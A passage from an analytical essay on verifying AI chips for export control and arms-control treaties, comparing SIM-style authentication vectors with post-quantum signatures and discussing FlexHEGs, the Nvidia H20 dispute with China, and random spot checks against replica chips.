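| Withholds vectors | Its own customers have no service abroad | The inspection stops, which the owner may welcome |
| Learns where someone is testing a device | It can send the subscriber's calls to the right country | It can warn the chip's owner |

Money explains most of the difference. Before two operators accept each other's subscribers, they sign a roaming agreement, usually based on the GSMA's templates. The visited network records each visitor's usage and bills the home operator in a standard format, and the two companies, or clearing houses acting for them, settle the balance regularly. To limit fraud, industry rules call for visited networks to report usage within about four hours, and a network that reports late may have to bear the loss. The GSMA also runs an accreditation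 scheme in which auditors visit the factories that put keys on SIM cards.

Both operators keep their own records of thousands of small transactions, so each has many chances to notice when something is wrong. A partner that cheats can expect billing disputes and eventually the end of the agreement. An inspector has no independent records or unpaid bills that would later reveal that the authority had vouched for a replica.

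Phone users help with authentication too, because they want networks to recognise their phones. A smuggled chip works as well if nobody tests it, so its owner gains by keeping it away from inspectors. That would change if the chip stopped running without regular authentication, as it would under Petrie's licensing proposal or Representative Foster's planned bill. But whoever held the keys could then switch the chip off, which would give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to distrust the key holder.

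### Roaming between hostile states

Political rivalry alone doesn't stop roaming. Chinese and American travelers can use their phones in each other's countries, although each government accuses the other of spying through telecommunications equipment.

War and long diplomatic breaks have stopped roaming. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's operators blocked phones with Russian and Belarusian SIM cards to keep invading troops off their networks. In October 2025, Russia began cutting off mobile data and texts for the first 24 hours after a foreign SIM card connected in the country, which officials presented as a defence against drones. No American operator offered roaming in Cuba until 2015, the year the United States and Cuba restored diplomatic relations.

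In each of these cases, governments and operators chose to stop serving certain subscribers, and the protocol gave the other side no way to object. The cryptography did not fail. Operators can tolerate this because they lose some revenue and their customers buy a local SIM card, but it is a serious weakness for an arms inspectorate. Tests are most valuable when relations are deteriorating, which is also when a key authority is most likely to withhold authentication vectors.

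### An exporter checking its own chips

Whether the key authority can be trusted matters least when it is checking chips for its own benefit. Suppose the U.S. Department of Commerce holds the keys for American chips in Malaysia and rents a server in Kuala Lumpur to measure how long they take to reply. Commerce would gain nothing by deceiving itself, but it would have to worry about the hosting company, which could read anything on the server.

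Vectors suit this arrangement well because the hosting company sees only challenges and hashes, and so cannot imitate a chip. It could still leak challenges early or report false response times, so Commerce would need the same safeguards as any other inspector.

Like a phone user, an honest buyer may also have a reason to cooperate. New American rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the rules another hurdle, but said his company would adopt Nvidia's location software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

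A customer who promised to keep its chips connected has to explain why any stop reporting, so a disconnection is more conspicuous. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, objects that the same chips go into sensitive American government, military and business systems. Someone who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could locate those systems or perhaps disable them. The best reply is to keep the mechanism very simple. A chip that only answers challenges has no data on its own location and no shutdown command to exploit. In the vector protocol, an outsider without vectors cannot get an answer from the chip at all. Commerce could also leave the keys out of chips for sensitive American sites.

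Protecting the key database would be harder. In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered a breach in which intruders had stolen SIM keys and other data belonging to more than 20 million subscribers. The company offered its customers free replacement SIM cards, but replacing AI chips would be too expensive.

### A regulator that depends on a foreign vendor

A regulator in the country where the chips are has less reason to trust the key holder, as a dispute in China showed. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit relevant materials.

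The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) explains that the regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act. In its notice, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, but Chinese officials published no evidence that the H20 contained them.

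Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its chips have none of these features and never should, because hackers could exploit them. The post cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a key escrow system, which would give the government access to keys for reading users' messages. Nvidia objects that escrow creates a central weakness for adversaries to attack, and this objection applies equally to a database of keys for AI chips.

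A denial from Nvidia could not settle the matter. InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* reported that a commentary from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked for "convincing security proofs". The China Media Project found that the commentary had appeared only on the newspaper's WeChat account, in the more personal voice of one of its editors, though many news outlets took it for a formal statement of the party's position. Chinascope reports that Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, noted that Nvidia had offered no technical evidence. He said building trust would take technical audits, code reviews or verification by a third party.

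China may also have had commercial motives, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. In September 2025 the same regulator barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from testing another Nvidia chip made for China, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*. By January 2026, The Decoder (2026) was reporting that Beijing would let companies buy the more powerful H200 for commercial use but keep it out of the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure. A country that distrusts a vendor can therefore limit where the vendor's chips are used, even before it has a better way to test them.

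SIM-style keys would have made this dispute worse. The Chinese regulator would have had to ask Nvidia or the American government for authentication vectors, and so reveal which data centres it planned to inspect. Every chip would also have contained a secret shared with a foreign authority. The chip would have accepted that authority's messages, and nobody in China could have checked the authority's calculations. A suspicious regulator would want to know whether the chip might obey hidden instructions from that authority, like those a home operator can put in the authentication management field (AMF).

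#### Adding the regulator's own key

The regulator could avoid asking the vendor for vectors by adding its own key. When a shipment arrived, the regulator's engineers would confirm that each chip worked and load a second secret key into the protected circuit. The regulator would then be the key authority for its own tests, so its inspectors could carry vectors from its own database, and neither Nvidia nor the American government would know about the visits.

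A second key, held by the regulator, solves the problem of access, but the regulator would still be storing it in a circuit that Nvidia designed. If the circuit had a backdoor, Nvidia could read that key too. A regulator that can trust the circuit could get the same independence more simply by recording each chip's public key on arrival, since it would have no secrets to load or protect.

### A treaty between rivals

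Nuclear arms control raised a similar question decades ago, when one country wanted to put sensors on another's territory, for example to detect underground tests. The monitoring country feared that the host would forge the data, and the host feared that the sensors would send back more information than the treaty allowed.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, described a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). His method links two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party. Each party needs to trust only its own system, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire. Every party can read all the data, so the host can check that nothing else is leaving the country. The method can also persuade outsiders that the data are genuine.

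Nobody appears to have applied this method to AI chips, but an adaptation of the vector protocol could work as follows:

1. The United States and China each make a small security chip containing their own keys, and engineers attach one of each to every AI chip that the treaty covers.
2. A Chinese inspector in Texas uses vectors from China's key authority to test the Chinese security chip. An American inspector in Inner Mongolia does the reverse.
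3. An inspector from a third country, such as Brazil, gets a vector from each authority and accepts the AI chip only if both answers are right.

The American authority could no longer fake a missing chip's response by itself, because its replica would lack the Chinese key. The Brazilian inspector would be safe as long as the two governments did not conspire, which seems a reasonable assumption about rivals.

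Disputes would remain. If the American answer was right and the Chinese answer wrong, China might say it had found a replica, while the United States might say China had deliberately issued a bad hash. The Brazilian inspector could not tell which was true without examining the chip.

The United States could also remove the Chinese security chip from a genuine AI chip and attach it to a replica. Both answers would still be right while the genuine chip ran in secret elsewhere. Two keys are therefore of little use unless each is bound to the hardware it represents.

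#### Hardware that both sides can trust

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed solution to the binding problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, including the private key with which it signs its reports. The designs would be public, and all the countries concerned would monitor production.

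The processor could report, for example, that a model's training had stayed below an agreed computing limit, without revealing the model. This would do some of the work of a neutral inspector, since rival states would have trouble finding a person or institution they both considered neutral.

Rival blocs would still have to agree on who builds the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could supply a processor built to the same specification. Both processors would handle every message, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also nest their enclosures. A backdoor in one bloc's part would then be useless without a matching one in the other's.

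Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be affordable if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. But it makes sabotage easier, because a hidden flaw that made one processor give a different result at a chosen moment would stop the chip. The blocs would have to examine each other's processors closely before relying on them.

Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop, and that early versions would still need occasional physical inspections. In the meantime, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests attaching separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, some of which could work with existing chips.

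FlexHEGs also weaken the case for authentication vectors. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor needs public-key cryptography to check updates and sign certificates. If two rivals trust the enclosure enough to believe its output, the device can generate its own private key and sign with it, so neither side needs a database of the other's secrets.

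#### Spot checks

Physical inspections are the best safeguard against an authority that vouches for replicas. Inspectors can choose chips at random and have each one run a calculation that a cheap replica could not finish in time. They can also take a few to a laboratory to examine. In the example at the start of this section, 2,000 of the 10,000 declared chips were replicas. An inspector who examined 14 chips chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one replica.

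| Share of declared chips that are replicas | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | about 300 |

The numbers hardly depend on the size of the data centre, so the method suits large sites. But they apply only if the inspector chooses the chips and the owner cannot swap any after learning which were chosen.

Random checks would also help in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished security devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. If they had tampered with 100, it would be about 10%. This sampling rate would therefore be more useful against a plan to corrupt a whole production line than against a few compromised devices.

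Spot checks complement cryptography if the authority signs its results. If an inspector opens a device that the authority has just certified as chip 5513 and finds a replica, the signed result helps show other governments that the authority was wrong. The authority might blame a thief who had extracted the key, but ten replicas with ten different keys would be harder to explain. Issuing false certificates would then be risky for the authority, much as vouching for a false subscriber can leave a home operator with the bill.

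Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips aren't moved. The obstacle is political, since the state has to let the inspectors in.

### Choosing between vectors and signatures

Authentication vectors are preferable when the organisation that holds the keys also wants the test results. An exporting government with rented servers abroad is in this position. It can use a small, fast circuit in each chip, control exactly who tests the chips and keep a record of every test. Vectors suit it only if it can protect a central database and does not need to convince other governments of the results.

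Fast symmetric answers make delay-based location checks harder to cheat, and an inspector can get them without a key authority. The chip signs once to prove its identity, agrees on a temporary key with the inspector using ML-KEM, and uses that key to answer the timed challenges. A chip maker would need to choose authentication vectors for speed only if the chip had no room for post-quantum algorithms or could not run them safely.

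Some states might like that a vector proves so little to outsiders, because a government could let a rival count its chips without giving the rival a signed inventory to publish. But the vectors would also be of little help if the government later needed to prove to a third country that it had kept the agreement.

Post-quantum signatures are the better choice where inspectors distrust the key holder or several governments have to accept the same result. Researchers in nuclear monitoring have favoured public keys for similar reasons. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, a Sandia paper from 1992, considered them important for treaties between two countries and among many. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended them for the test ban's worldwide monitoring system. If all the treaty's members had shared a symmetric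 key with a seismic station, any of them could have forged the station's readings.

More recent designs follow the same principle. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes sensors that sign their data at the source, number each message and destroy their private keys if tampered with. Such a system can still use symmetric keys internally. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that uses both secret and public keys. It checks that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs the data and passes them to the host country, which can review them and remove sensitive parts before the monitoring country sees them.

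A data centre could have a similar box, vetted by both sides, that held the symmetric keys of the chips in the building and signed its test results. The chips would need only small circuits, and foreign inspectors could check the signatures without asking a distant authority for vectors. But the inspectors would have to trust the box as much as they would otherwise trust the authority, so they would want to open one occasionally.
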